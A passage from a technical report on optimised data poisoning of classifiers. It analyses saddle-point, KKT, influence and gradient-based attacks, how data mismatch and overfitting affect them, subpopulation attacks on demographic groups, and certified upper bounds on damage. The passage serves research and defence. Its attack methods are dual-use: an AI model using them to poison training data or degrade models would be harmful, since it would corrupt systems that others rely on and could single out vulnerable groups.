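Splitting works more generally because the combined loss is a sum over poison points, so it is linear in the share of the poison at each location. Classical minimax theorems allow the swap for a function that is linear in one argument and convex in the other. With a finite number of points, a small gap can remain. Steinhardt and colleagues prove that this gap is at most the algorithm's average regret, which is the average amount by which the losses of the successive models exceed those of the best fixed model in hindsight. With a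 suitable step size, average regret shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of poison points.

Neural networks have non-convex losses, so the proof does not cover them. An attacker could still run the algorithm on a network, but without any guarantee that the result is close to the best possible attack.

### When the training loss can stand in for the deployment loss

Koh and colleagues state that the first approximation depends on three conditions. The clean training data must come from the same distribution as the test data, there must be enough of it, and the victim must regularise the model suitably.

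The last two conditions rule out attacks that exploit overfitting, in which the poison leads the victim to a model that fits the clean training points well and new points badly. Steinhardt and colleagues use a standard result for linear models whose loss changes no faster than the classification score. Let ρ be the largest permitted length of the parameter vector, R the largest length of an input and n the number of clean points. With probability 1 − δ, the clean training loss differs from the expected loss by at most

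ρR · (√(4/n) + √(log(1/δ)/(2n))).

With 10,000 clean points and δ = 0.01, the bound is about 0.035 · ρR. It holds for all permitted parameters at once, which is necessary because the attacker chooses the poison after seeing the training data. Quadrupling the amount of data or halving the limit on the parameters halves the bound.

More data do not help if the training and deployment distributions differ, because the training loss converges to its expected value under the training distribution. An attacker who used the bilevel problem could correct for this with validation data that resembled the deployment data. The saddle-point attacker cannot, and depends on the victim having collected representative training data. Victims usually try to do this anyway, so an indiscriminate attacker may get the match without any effort. The attacker still needs the clean training set or surrogate data that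 resemble it.

The approximation fails for targeted attacks. Suppose a spammer wants a filter to accept the spammer's own messages and treat all other mail as before. Success would hardly change the average loss on the clean training set, so the spammer can't use this loss to guide the attack. Koh and colleagues therefore use their saddle-point attack only for indiscriminate attacks. They note that two other attacks in the same paper work with any choice of test data, because both use the test data directly.

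### Poison that raises only its own loss

The inequality between the clean loss and the combined loss always holds, but it may be very loose. The difference between its two sides is ε · L(θ*; D_p), the poison's contribution to the combined loss. An attacker can therefore raise the combined loss by planting points that the victim's model fits badly, even if the model remains accurate on everything else.

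The mean estimator is an extreme case. Its lowest combined loss is half the variance of the combined data, so a saddle-point attacker tries to spread the data out, but harming the victim requires moving the mean. As before, the table leaves out the clean points' variance.

| Position of the four poison points | Estimate θ | Combined loss | Rise in clean loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two at −10, two at 10 | 0 | 2.00 | 0 |
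| One at −10, three at 10 | 0.2 | 1.98 | 0.02 |
| Four at 10 | 0.4 | 1.92 | 0.08 |

When every point is at one of the extremes, the combined loss is 2 − ½θ² and the damage is ½θ². Any damage to the victim lowers the attacker's score by the same amount, so the attack with the highest score does no harm.

The gradient algorithm finds this harmless attack. It starts at θ = 0, where 10 and −10 are equally bad, and might choose 10. The model then moves slightly above zero, which makes −10 the worst point. The algorithm chooses −10, the model moves slightly below zero, and the algorithm chooses 10 again. After four rounds, it has placed two poison points at each end.

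This objective usually works better against classifiers with many parameters, because they can often fit the poison. If a support vector machine fits all the poison well, the poison adds no hinge loss and the combined loss comes entirely from the clean data. In experiments on two image datasets, Steinhardt and colleagues found that the model fitted the poison almost perfectly, except at small poisoning fractions. Koh and colleagues explain that when there is little poison, the model can reach a lower total loss by fitting the clean points well, even if it makes large errors on the poison. The substitution is therefore least reliable at the small fractions that real attackers are most likely to control.

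Regularisation makes it hard for both approximations to hold at once. A strict limit on the parameters keeps the training loss close to the deployment loss, but it also makes the model less able to fit the poison, which loosens the inequality.

Lu and colleagues object to the reduction on similar grounds, arguing that its training objective does not necessarily reflect the poison's effect on test data. But they accept it for data owners who alter an entire dataset to make it useless for training, and suggest that it may be the only workable approach in that case.

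### Adding target parameters

Koh and colleagues repair the objective by giving the attacker a model to aim for. The attacker first chooses target parameters, θ_target, that have a high test loss but a fairly low loss on the clean training data. Every poison point must then satisfy one further constraint:

ℓ(θ_target; x, y) ≤ τ,

where τ is a threshold that the attacker sets. The algorithm still looks for points with a high loss under the current model, but only among those that the target model fits well. The victim can reduce the loss on such points by moving towards the target, which raises the test loss.

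This repair works on the mean estimator if the threshold τ is strict. Suppose the target is 0.4 and τ is 46.08, the loss of a point at 10 under that target. Poison points must then lie between −9.2 and 10. Four points at 10 give a combined loss of 1.92, compared with 1.85 for two points at each end of the range, so the attack with the highest score is now also the most harmful one. With τ = 50, the range would start at −9.6, and a mixture of three points at one end and one at the other would again score highest.

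The attacker still needs some way to choose the target, which brings back the need for the validation data that the reduction had removed. If the validation mean is 0.1, for instance, a target of −0.4 does more harm than one of 0.4, but an attacker with only the clean training data has no reason to prefer it. Koh and colleagues generate candidate targets by training on the clean data plus test examples with flipped labels, and keep the candidate that leads to the most damage on the test set. Their repaired attack therefore uses the training loss as its objective but relies on test data to choose the target. An attacker without the test set would have to use a validation set instead, and that set would again need to resemble the deployment data.

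Lu and colleagues doubt that the repair extends to neural networks. Attackers usually obtain target parameters by flipping labels, and non-convex models appear to be robust to label flipping. Even if an attacker finds target parameters, those parameters may not solve the original bilevel problem.

### How the attacks compare on real data

Koh and colleagues compared the saddle-point attack, which they call min-max, with their influence and KKT attacks. The influence attack follows the hypergradient of the test loss. The KKT attack, named after the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker optimality conditions, starts from target parameters and searches for poison that makes the gradient of the victim's training loss zero at those parameters.

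The main comparison uses the Enron spam dataset, with 4,137 training emails and 1,035 test emails. The victim trains a linear support vector machine after applying one of five data filters, each of which removes 5 per cent of every class. A poisoning fraction of 3 per cent is about 124 planted emails. The table shows the lowest error that the attack achieved against any of the five filters.

| Attack on the Enron data | Test error | Time to reach 17 per cent error |
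|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9% | – |
| Influence | 18.3% | 286 minutes |
| KKT | 22.5% | 27 seconds |
| Min-max with target parameters | 23.7% | 28 minutes |
| Min-max without target parameters | 10.0% | – |

The min-max attack did the most damage, but only partly because it replaces the validation loss with the training loss. Without target parameters, it was the weakest of the four attacks. The KKT attack, which doesn't use the training loss as a proxy, came within about a percentage point of the best result. The two strongest attacks both use target parameters, which probably explain most of their advantage over the influence attack. Koh and colleagues also note that the influence attack can get stuck in poor local solutions.

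The 10.0 per cent error reflects two effects. The unrepaired attack produces poison with a high loss, which is less harmful in itself and also easier for a filter that discards badly fitted points to remove. This filter held the error down to 10.0 per cent, so the result does not isolate how much the loose inequality reduced the damage.

The attacks that avoid the Hessian were faster. The influence attack took about ten times as long as min-max and more than 600 times as long as KKT, even though it was the only one that had a graphics processor. The 28 minutes for min-max is the time it took to process its first target, which already gave an error of 23.0 per cent.

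On IMDB, a set of 25,000 film reviews with almost 90,000 word features, the influence attack was too slow to run. With 3 per cent poison, min-max raised the error from 11.9 to 29.2 per cent and KKT raised it to 27.8 per cent. Min-max also extends easily to more than two classes, because it chooses a label for each poison point as it goes along. On all ten MNIST digits, it raised the error from 7.5 to 13.7 per cent. The other two attacks would have to search over the proportions of poison in each class, which quickly becomes impractical.

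In all of these experiments, the attacker saw the clean training set and the test set, which came from the same distribution. The results therefore show what the reduction can achieve when its assumption about the data holds.

#### A wrong guess about the victim's training

Koh and colleagues did test a different mismatch, between the training procedure the attacker assumed and the one the victim used. The attacker optimised the Enron poison for a regularisation strength of 0.09, while the victim's actual strength ranged from 0.009 to 0.9. At 0.009, against a filter based on distance from the class centres, the min-max attack still produced a 22 per cent error, while the error from the influence attack fell below 10 per cent.

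With this filter, stronger regularisation generally increased the victim's error. This is evidence that the attacks do not work by exploiting overfitting, because if they did, regularisation would have reduced the damage. Koh and colleagues suggest that a heavily regularised model cannot fit the clean and poison points together, and loses some accuracy on the clean ones.

They also changed the victim's optimiser to a single pass of stochastic gradient descent, and in a separate test replaced the hinge loss with the logistic loss. All three attacks remained effective against four of the filters, but the filter that discards badly fitted points greatly reduced the damage. So an attacker can make some errors about the inner problem without weakening the attack much, at least with a linear model. None of these tests changes the data, so they don't show what happens when the attacker's data are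 unrepresentative.

### An upper bound on the damage

Steinhardt and colleagues originally used the reduction on behalf of the defender. For a convex loss, the value of

L(θ; D_train) + ε · (the highest loss in F)

at any θ is an upper limit on the clean loss that an attacker restricted to F can cause. The algorithm lowers this limit from round to round while it also constructs an attack, so it brackets the worst combined loss from both sides. The poison's own loss, which misleads an attacker, does not invalidate the limit, because including it can only make the limit higher.

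To extend the limit to deployment, the defender must assume that the clean training loss is close to the deployment loss and that the victim's filter removes few important clean points. Under these assumptions, a limit on the average hinge loss is also a limit on the error rate, since every misclassified point has a hinge loss of at least 1.

Steinhardt and colleagues calculated such limits for a filter that removes points too far from the true centre of their class. On MNIST ones and sevens, with 13,007 training images, the error could not exceed 7 per cent even with a poisoning fraction of 30 per cent. On a smaller dataset of dogs and fish, the limit was 10 per cent. The highest error their attacks caused on either dataset was 4 per cent. Gradient search on the test loss did less damage than the saddle-point attack, apparently because it stopped at local solutions. An attacker can therefore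 do more damage by optimising an imperfect objective that is easier to solve than by optimising the right one poorly.

The text datasets were much less secure. With the same type of filter in place, only 3 per cent poison raised the error on IMDB from 12 to 23 per cent. The upper limits for text were well above the damage from the best attacks, partly because the calculation allowed fractional word counts. Steinhardt and colleagues attribute the vulnerability to the large number of irrelevant features, which enlarge F without separating the classes better.

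The global solver for logistic regression in the previous section also calculates upper limits, but it performs poorly even on much smaller problems. The saddle-point calculation can handle 784 features because the swapped problem is convex, but it bounds a larger quantity. For the mean estimator, the greatest possible rise in the clean loss is 0.08, while the saddle-point limit is 2.00 × 100/96, or about 2.08, which is 26 times as high.

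The limits apply only to a fixed F. If the victim computes the filter from data that already contain poison, F changes with the attack and the duality proof fails. For the digits one and seven, Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify safety with up to 5 per cent poison. At 30 per cent, an attack on the data-dependent filter raised the error to 40 per cent, compared with a limit of 7 per cent for a fixed filter.

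The guarantee also doesn't cover victim models with a non-convex loss, because poison might steer training into a bad local minimum. The calculation also requires clean data, which the victim may not have. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore recommend the calculation for comparing defences at the design stage, not as a guarantee for a deployed model.

### A test problem for min-max solvers

Researchers who develop general methods for min-max problems have adopted the reduction as a benchmark. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Min-Max Optimization without Gradients*, used it to test a solver that uses only a function's values and estimates gradients from how those values change along random directions.

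Their attacker perturbs existing records instead of injecting new ones, adding the same vector to 15 per cent of the training points, with a limit on the change to each feature. The attacker chooses the vector to maximise the lowest regularised training loss that a logistic regression model can reach. The attack reduced test accuracy from 94 per cent to below 70 per cent, about as far as a solver that had the true gradients did. Within 500 seconds, it also reduced accuracy much further than a competing method based on Bayesian optimisation did.

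All the perturbed points share one vector, so the attacker cannot split the poison between locations, and the argument for swapping the maximum and the minimum no longer applies. The solver therefore alternates between a step for the attacker and a step for the model. This scheme fails on the bilevel problem but works here because the poison appears in the training loss. Liu and colleagues prove that their method approaches a stationary point, to within an error that depends on how many data points and random directions it samples per step.

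The paper describes the attacker as having no knowledge of the training objective or the clean data. However, the solver needs the value of the training loss for perturbations and model parameters it chooses. An attacker would therefore need some way to query the victim's loss on the victim's data, which is considerable access even without seeing the records.

*Efficient Single-Loop Stochastic Algorithms for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Optimization* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compares four solvers on almost the same problem. A single-loop solver updates both sides once per round, without first solving the inner problem. The data are 1,000 synthetic points with 100 normally distributed features, and the attacker perturbs 10 per cent of the training points. After 200 rounds, the two new solvers had reduced test accuracy to 38 and 40 per cent, and the two older ones to 45 and 49 per cent.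 The new solvers took about 3 seconds each, and the older ones took 5 and 10 seconds.

These attacks are very damaging, since random guessing would score about 50 per cent, but the set-up favours the attacker. The perturbation can change every feature by up to 2, or twice the feature's standard deviation. Jiang and colleagues' formula for the training loss also averages the perturbed and clean points separately and then adds the two averages. A perturbed point therefore counts nine times as much as a clean one, and the same perturbation would probably do less harm to a victim who weights all points equally.

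## What it means for the attacker's data to match

Papers on optimised poisoning usually assume that all the data come from one distribution. In their survey, Cinà and colleagues describe the bilevel problem with the victim and the attacker both computing their losses on data from the same distribution. This assumption combines three separate matches between distributions, and an attacker may have one without the others.

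"Match" can refer to three relationships. The attacker's validation set can match the deployment distribution. The surrogate data can match the clean training set, which matters only to an attacker who cannot see that set. The clean training set can match the deployment distribution, which the victim wants even without an attacker.

In the bilevel attack, the attacker measures the damage on a separate validation set, so the attack does not depend on the match between training and deployment data. The saddle-point attack does, because it uses the training loss in place of the validation loss.

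| Attack | Validation set must match deployment data | Surrogate data must match clean training set | Clean training set must match deployment data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilevel | Yes | Yes, if the attacker cannot see the clean training set | No |
| Saddle-point | Has no validation set | Yes, if the attacker cannot see the clean training set | Yes |
| Saddle-point with target parameters | Yes, to choose the target | Yes, if the attacker cannot see the clean training set | Yes |

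In practice, a bilevel attacker often also needs the victim's training data to match the deployment data. Many attackers have no independent source of validation data, so they hold back part of the training data or the surrogate data. Such a validation set represents the deployment data only if the victim's training data do.

### Test points, fresh points and points from elsewhere

Studies also differ in how closely the validation set is related to the examples used to measure the damage. Koh and colleagues give the attacker the test points themselves. They defend this as a worst case that a defender should plan for, and add that it is realistic for some targeted attacks. For example, if an attacker wants a fake-news classifier to accept every page from a certain website, those pages are the test examples, and the attacker can collect them in advance.

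This access is much harder to justify for an indiscriminate attack. Koh and colleagues measure the damage on the same Enron emails that the attacker used to choose the target parameters, so the error on new mail from the same source could be lower than they report.

A more realistic attacker has fresh points from the deployment distribution but not the test points. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) use this set-up in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* to attack an image classifier. They divide the CIFAR-10 images at random, give the attacker 10,000 for validation, and measure the damage on 10,000 others. The two sets differ only by chance, and a larger validation set would reduce that difference.

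If the validation points come from a different population from the one the attacker wants to harm, collecting more of them does not help, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the damage to the wrong population.

### What a mismatch does to a single step

The hypergradient formula can be used to calculate how a mismatch affects one small step of the attack. The derivation below was written for this report and does not come from a published paper.

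Write C for the matrix of mixed derivatives, ∂²ℓ/∂θ∂x. The attacker moves the poison point by a small multiple t of the hypergradient:

dx = −(t/N) · Cᵀ H⁻¹ g_val.

The victim retrains, and the parameters shift by

dθ* = −(1/N) · H⁻¹ C · dx = (t/N²) · H⁻¹ C Cᵀ H⁻¹ g_val.

Let g_dep be the gradient of the deployment loss at the victim's current parameters. To first order, the deployment loss changes by g_depᵀ dθ*, which is

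(t/N²) · g_depᵀ H⁻¹ C Cᵀ H⁻¹ g_val.

With several poison points, the sum of CCᵀ over all of them replaces the single product.

If the validation and deployment gradients are equal, this expression is a squared length and cannot be negative, so the step either raises the deployment loss or leaves it unchanged. Otherwise it is the dot product of two vectors, CᵀH⁻¹g_dep and CᵀH⁻¹g_val. Up to a constant factor, these are the steps the attacker would take using the deployment data and the validation set, respectively. The attacker's step raises the deployment loss if the angle between the vectors is less than 90 degrees and lowers it if the angle is greater, so a mismatch can weaken the attack, cancel it or make it help the victim.

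The matrix H⁻¹ gives extra weight to flat directions, in which the training loss has little curvature. Suppose a model has two parameters, with curvatures of 1 and 0.1, and C is the identity matrix. A validation gradient of (1, 0.2) and a deployment gradient of (1, −0.2) are only 23 degrees apart. Multiplying by H⁻¹ turns them into (1, 2) and (1, −2), whose dot product is −3, so the attacker's step lowers the deployment loss.

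A mismatch between the validation and deployment data does not weaken the attack if their gradients differ only in directions in which the poison cannot move the parameters. A single poison image with 784 pixels, for example, can move the parameters of a large network in at most 784 independent directions.

The same calculation covers surrogate data. The attacker then computes the step from a stand-in model, with its own matrices Ĉ and Ĥ and its own validation gradient ĝ_val, but the victim's real model responds through C and H. The change in deployment loss is proportional to

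g_depᵀ H⁻¹ C Ĉᵀ Ĥ⁻¹ ĝ_val.

This is no longer a squared length even if the validation set matches the deployment data perfectly, so good validation data cannot make up for a bad model of the victim.

The result depends on the same assumptions about the victim's training as the hypergradient does, and it describes only a single step that is small enough to stay within the attacker's limits.

### The mean estimator with the wrong validation data

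In a complete attack on the learner that estimates a mean, the learner trains on 96 clean points with mean 0 and 4 poison points between −10 and 10, so the attacker can put the estimate θ anywhere from −0.4 to 0.4.

Suppose the attacker's validation set has a mean of 0.5. The hypergradient (θ − 0.5)/100 is negative over the whole range, so every poison point moves down to −10 and the estimate ends at −0.4. If the deployment data have mean m, their loss changes by

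½(−0.4 − m)² − ½m² = 0.08 + 0.4m.

| Deployment mean m | Change in deployment loss | Largest rise any attacker could cause |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| −0.2 | 0 | 0.16 |
| −0.5 | −0.12 | 0.28 |

At m = −0.5 the attack helps the victim. The clean training data had a mean of 0, which was already too high for deployment, and the poison corrects part of the error. The attacker would see only the validation loss, which rises by 0.28, and would conclude that the attack had worked.

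The term 0.4m is the first-order effect and changes sign with m. The constant 0.08 is the second-order effect, which is the same whichever direction the attacker pushes. Because of this constant, the attack still does some harm when m is between −0.2 and 0, where the first-order term alone would predict a benefit to the victim.

Bad surrogate data can mislead the attacker too. Suppose the validation and deployment means are both 0.1, so they match exactly, but the attacker replaces the clean training set with surrogate data whose mean is 0.3. Without any push from the poison, the stand-in model's estimate is 0.288. Because this is above 0.1, pushing upwards raises the validation loss more on the stand-in model, so the attacker does that. The victim's real estimate goes to 0.4 and the deployment loss rises by 0.04, whereas pushing downwards would have raised it by 0.12.

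### Why matching data give little direction at first

An indiscriminate attacker wants a validation set that represents everything the model will process. If the victim's training data are also representative, the two sets have the same distribution. Training brings the gradient of the clean training loss to zero, so the gradient of the validation loss at the same parameters is close to zero too, and what remains is mostly sampling noise. This is a drawback for the attacker, who starts near a minimum of the validation loss, where small parameter changes in any direction barely affect it.

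In the toy learner, the hypergradient is exactly zero when the validation mean is 0 and all four poison points are at 0, so the attack never starts. Real attacks avoid this because their starting points disturb the model. Koh and colleagues, for instance, start the influence attack from copies of training points with flipped labels. Once the parameters have moved away from the clean optimum, the validation gradient points towards higher validation loss and the attack can follow it.

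Such an attack moves the parameters a distance d from the minimum of the loss, which raises the loss by an amount proportional to d². For small poisoning fractions, d is roughly proportional to the fraction, so halving the poison cuts the increase in loss to about a quarter. For the mean estimator, using two poison points at −10 instead of four reduces the increase from 0.08 to 0.021.

A targeted attacker has an easier start because the gradient for a particular group can be large at the clean optimum, where only the average gradient over all the training data is zero. If the group makes up 1 per cent of the data, the average gradient for the other examples points the opposite way and is only 1/99 as long. To first order, a step that raises the group's loss therefore lowers the average loss on the other examples very slightly. The damage to the group also grows in proportion to the amount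 of poison rather than to its square, at least at first.

Koh and colleagues note that an indiscriminate attacker has to change the model substantially, while a targeted attacker may be able to cause an error on one test point by adding 50 poison points. They also describe a backdoor attack that needs no knowledge of the model or the training set and takes its examples from an external dataset.

The argument is weaker for models whose training and validation losses behave differently. A large neural network can fit its training data almost perfectly and still make errors on new examples, so its validation gradient may be far from zero. A penalty on the size of the parameters has a similar but smaller effect, because training stops where the penalty balances the data loss instead of where the gradient of the data loss is zero.

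### Choosing a group on purpose

An attacker may want a validation set that differs from the training data. *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks* (2020) formulates the attacker's problem in a way that allows for this. The attacker maximises some objective on a set of target points, and the choice of points makes the attack indiscriminate or targeted. If the points come from one group of users, they should resemble future examples from that group, but they need not resemble the rest of the deployment data.

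*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) studies attacks on a subpopulation, which the attacker defines with a filter function that returns 1 for members and 0 for everyone else. The target damage is the rise in the error rate among members, and the collateral damage is the rise among everyone else. A filter that selects all examples gives an indiscriminate attack, and one that selects a single example gives the narrowest targeted attack.

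The attacker cannot see the victim's training set or trained parameters, but has auxiliary data from the same distribution. Only damage on test points that the attacker has not seen counts, whereas earlier attacks targeted a fixed list of images. The attacker can choose the group to target from annotations such as age and race, or use a clustering algorithm to find examples that a neural network represents similarly.

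Most of the experiments use a simple attack that copies members of the group from the auxiliary data and gives them a wrong label. Against a large pretrained network on CIFAR-10, it raised the error in the five worst-hit of 100 clusters by an average of 62 percentage points. This took about 180 poison images for 25,000 clean ones (0.7 per cent), and the error on all other images rose by only 1.3 points. An attacker who had to target a particular group might do much less damage, because these were the most vulnerable clusters. The increase in error fell to about 16 points when the attacker used a different type of network from the victim's to find the clusters.

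Groups chosen by annotation were usually harder to attack, but some effects were still large. In a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, the attack lowered accuracy for Black women with a high school education from 91.4 to 76.7 per cent.

Jagielski and colleagues also optimised the poison for a classifier that predicts gender from photographs of faces, using examples from the group in place of the validation set. One version follows the influence formula, including the Hessian. Another needs less computation because it replaces the Hessian with the identity matrix, so the attacker only tries to align the poison's gradient with the group's. The table gives the average target damage over ten groups, each attacked with about as many poison points as it has members in the auxiliary data.

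| Method | Victim trains only the last layer | Victim trains the whole network |
|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | 8.4 points | 23.5 points |
| Optimised without the Hessian | 15.5 points | 18.2 points |
| Optimised with the Hessian | 38.6 points | Too slow to run |

For the small model, including the Hessian more than doubled the damage compared with the version without it, but increased the time per attack from 40 seconds to 5.4 hours. On the full network, the version without the Hessian did worse than no optimisation. Data from the right group is therefore not enough if the attacker approximates the victim's training poorly.

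Another experiment by Jagielski and colleagues supports the idea that agreement between gradients matters. They used Witches' Brew, an existing targeted attack, to try to cause errors on 30 images at once with 500 poison images. The attack succeeded on 13.4 per cent of the 30 images when they came from one cluster, compared with 7.2 per cent when they were random images of the same class. This is probably because similar images have similar gradients, so a single change to the model can raise the loss on many of them. This would also explain why damage carries over from the group members the attacker holds to those the attacker has never seen.

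An accidental mismatch can still spoil an attack on a chosen group. If all the attacker's photographs of the group came from one studio, for example, the poison might work on studio portraits but fail on snapshots of the same people. A match here means that the attacker's examples resemble the group's own deployment data.

### A bound that covers every attack

The first-order formula describes small steps. If the loss has an upper limit, there is also a simple guarantee for any attack and any model. It uses the total variation distance (TV), the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of examples. TV is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

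If a loss always lies between 0 and B, the expected loss of a fixed model differs between two distributions by at most B · TV. Damage is the loss of the poisoned model minus the loss of the clean model, and each of these can differ by that much. Therefore

|damage in deployment − damage on the validation distribution| ≤ 2B · TV.

For the error rate, B is 1. Suppose an attack raises the victim's error by 5 percentage points on the validation distribution, and the total variation distance to the deployment distribution is 0.1. The bound allows a difference of 20 points, so the deployment error could rise by as much as 25 points or fall by as much as 15. The bound guarantees that the attack raises the deployment error only if the distance is below 0.025.

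Few pairs of real datasets are that similar. At a distance of 0.025, even the best possible classifier, shown one example at a time with an equal chance of coming from either source, would identify the source correctly only 51.25 per cent of the time. If some classifier can do this with 90 per cent accuracy, the distance is at least 0.8. The bound then permits a difference of 160 points or more, which rules out almost nothing.

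The bound is weak because total variation counts every difference, including those that do not affect the loss. If one camera left a faint mark in the corner of every photograph, the distance between its images and those of a camera that left no mark would be 1. A model that ignored the corner would perform equally well on both, so a large distance is no evidence that an attack will fail.

The guarantee also leaves some cases out. The squared and logistic losses have no upper limit, so the bound applies to them only if they are kept bounded, such as by restricting inputs and parameters. The bound also takes the victim's clean and poisoned models as given, so it does not cover an attacker who misjudges the victim's training because of bad surrogate data. It compares whole distributions, while a real attacker works with a finite sample.

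### Overfitting to the validation set

An attacker can overfit a finite validation set, just as a model can overfit its training data. The optimiser adjusts the poison to raise the loss on those particular examples, and in doing so it can exploit features that they share only by chance. The validation loss then overstates the damage to new examples, even though the validation examples and the new ones come from the same distribution.

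With the mean estimator, the attacker makes only one important decision, whether to push up or down. Suppose the deployment data follow a normal distribution with mean 0.1 and standard deviation 1, and the attacker starts with all the poison at 0. If the mean of the attacker's validation sample is negative, the attacker pushes the wrong way. The chance of this is 42 per cent with 4 validation points, 16 per cent with 100 and 2 per cent with 400.

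Larger attacks involve far more decisions. The clearest example of overfitting comes from an experiment by Engstrom and colleagues that was not an attack. It used the same kind of gradient to choose training data that would improve Google's language model Gemma-2B. The optimiser adjusted 270,679 weights, each of which set how many times one example appeared in the training data. Its objective was to lower the loss on only 57 sample questions for MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and only 23 for BBH, a set of reasoning tasks.

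Engstrom and colleagues tracked the loss on held-out samples, 228 for MMLU and 46 for BBH. This loss fell during optimisation, but the gap between it and the loss on the optimised samples widened, and some runs overfitted if they ran too long. To limit overfitting, they used only some of the optimised samples at each step and used the held-out samples to help decide when to stop. Compared with training on all the data, training on the selected data still raised accuracy on the final test questions from 41.2 to 42.5 per cent on MMLU and from 35.2 to 36.7 per cent on BBH.

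A poisoner could take the same precautions by holding back some validation data to check whether the damage generalises. The number of adjustable values does not by itself determine how badly an attack overfits. In their poisoning experiment, Engstrom and colleagues optimised about three million pixel values across 1,000 colour images, using 10,000 validation images, and the poison still did substantial damage on unseen test images.

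Solla and Royset directly measure the gap for a poisoning attack. Their victim fits a linear regression with 50 features to 100 training points, using penalties that keep the coefficients small. The attacker changes the training responses, which are the numbers the model learns to predict, by at most about 3 per cent of their overall size. The attacker has 100 validation points, and another 300 points serve as the test set. The same random process generates all of the data, so the training, validation and test sets have the same distribution.

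The table shows average errors over five generated datasets. The random search tried 2,000 permitted changes to the responses.

| Attack | Validation error | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.48 | Not reported |
| Random search | 11.3 | 10.7 |
| Bilevel attack, 101 gradient samples per step | 16.8 | 13.4 |
| Bilevel attack, 5 gradient samples per step | 17.0 | 13.3 |

The clean test error was probably close to the clean validation error, since the victim's model had used neither set. On that assumption, the bilevel attack raised the validation error by about 8.4 and the test error by about 4.9, so a little under 60 per cent of the increase carried over to the test set. About 80 per cent carried over for the random search, but its increase was much smaller. The bilevel attack exploited the particular validation points more than the random search did, but still raised the test error more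 than twice as much.

Results from five small synthetic datasets don't show how large the gap would be elsewhere, and the gap would probably be smaller for an attacker with more validation data. But they provide a baseline for experiments with mismatched data. If an attack does much less damage in deployment than on the attacker's validation set, part of the difference may be ordinary overfitting, which would have occurred even if the distributions had matched perfectly.

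## Attacks on neural networks when the data match

Measuring how much a mismatch weakens an attack requires a baseline in which the data match. Researchers usually get this baseline by splitting a single benchmark into the clean training set, the attacker's validation set and the test set. They also assume the attacker knows the victim's model and training procedure, so the conditions are close to ideal for the attack. Even so, indiscriminate attacks did little damage to neural networks until recently, and the damage still varies a lot with the method, model and dataset.

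### Total gradient descent ascent

Before 2022, most experiments used two-class problems or about a thousand training images, which made the attacks look stronger than they were. Lu and colleagues found that two older attacks became less effective as a training set of ones and sevens grew, even though the poisoning fraction stayed at 3 per cent. They therefore tested total gradient descent ascent on all ten classes of MNIST and CIFAR-10, holding back 30 per cent of the training images for the attacker's validation set. For CIFAR-10 this left 35,000 images for training and 15,000 for validation.

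The attack is clean-label and starts from real training images. The network that produces the poison first learns to reproduce ordinary images. Without this step, the damage to logistic regression fell from 2.8 percentage points to 0.3. The table shows how many percentage points each attack took off test accuracy after the victim trained from scratch on the clean and poison data. The convolutional networks apply the same small filters across the whole image, and ResNet-18 is a deeper one with 18 layers.

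| Victim's model | Clean accuracy | Label flipping | Back-gradient | Total gradient descent ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 92.35% | 1.52 | 2.53 | 2.79 |
| Three-layer network, MNIST | 98.04% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 1.50 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 99.13% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 1.11 |
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 69.44% | 0.45 | Too slow to run | 4.29 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 94.95% | 0.16 | Too slow to run | 5.54 |

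On MNIST, adding 3 per cent poison lowered accuracy by less than 3 percentage points. The drops look small partly because the models were so accurate before the attack. The error rate more than doubled for both the convolutional network on MNIST, from 0.9 to 2.0 per cent, and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

The older attacks barely affected the networks. Label flipping lowered accuracy by only about 0.1 points even when the attacker added as many mislabelled images as there were clean ones. The saddle-point reduction also failed, lowering the accuracy of logistic regression by 0.02 points and raising that of the convolutional network by 0.42 points. Matching data therefore do not help an attacker whose objective is wrong for the model.

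An attacker could do more damage than these results show. By default, the attacker takes one step for every 20 training steps of the model. When Lu and colleagues reversed the ratio, the drop for the three-layer network rose from 1.50 to 1.71 points, with about ten times the computation.

In 2026, Liao and colleagues improved the same attack further with a KFAC solver, which raised the drop in accuracy from 1.5 to 4.0 points for a small network on MNIST and from 2.0 to 3.4 points for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 figure is below the 4.3 points in the table, but the two experiments are not directly comparable because their network had a clean accuracy of only 64.3 per cent. They did not compare KFAC with the two newer attacks described below.

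#### When the attacker guesses the wrong model

Lu and colleagues also tested poison on models it was not designed for. The data stayed the same, and only the attacker's guess about the victim's model changed. The table's rows are the models on which the attacker optimised the poison, and its columns are the models the victim trained on MNIST.

| Attacker's model | Logistic regression | Three-layer network | Convolutional network |
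|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2.79 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Three-layer network | 0.13 | 1.50 | 0.62 |
| Convolutional network | 3.22 | 1.47 | 1.11 |

Poison made for logistic regression had less than 10 per cent as much effect on the three-layer network as poison made for that network. Poison made for the convolutional network worked on all three models. Researchers who change the attacker's data and model together could therefore mistake the effect of the wrong model for an effect of the data.

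The bottom row also shows a weakness in the solver. Poison designed for the convolutional network did more damage to logistic regression than poison designed for logistic regression. The attacker could have used the first set of images against logistic regression too, so the search on logistic regression probably stopped at a poor local solution.

### Gradient Cancelling

The small drops could mean that the attacks were badly optimised, or that poison cannot do much to a neural network. *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023) investigated this by comparing poisoning with direct edits to the model's parameters. Total gradient descent ascent had changed the three-layer network's parameters by 55 per cent of their overall size and lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, whereas a direct edit of 50 per cent lowered it by 20 points. The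 poison had changed the parameters enough to do serious harm, but in a direction that had little effect on accuracy.

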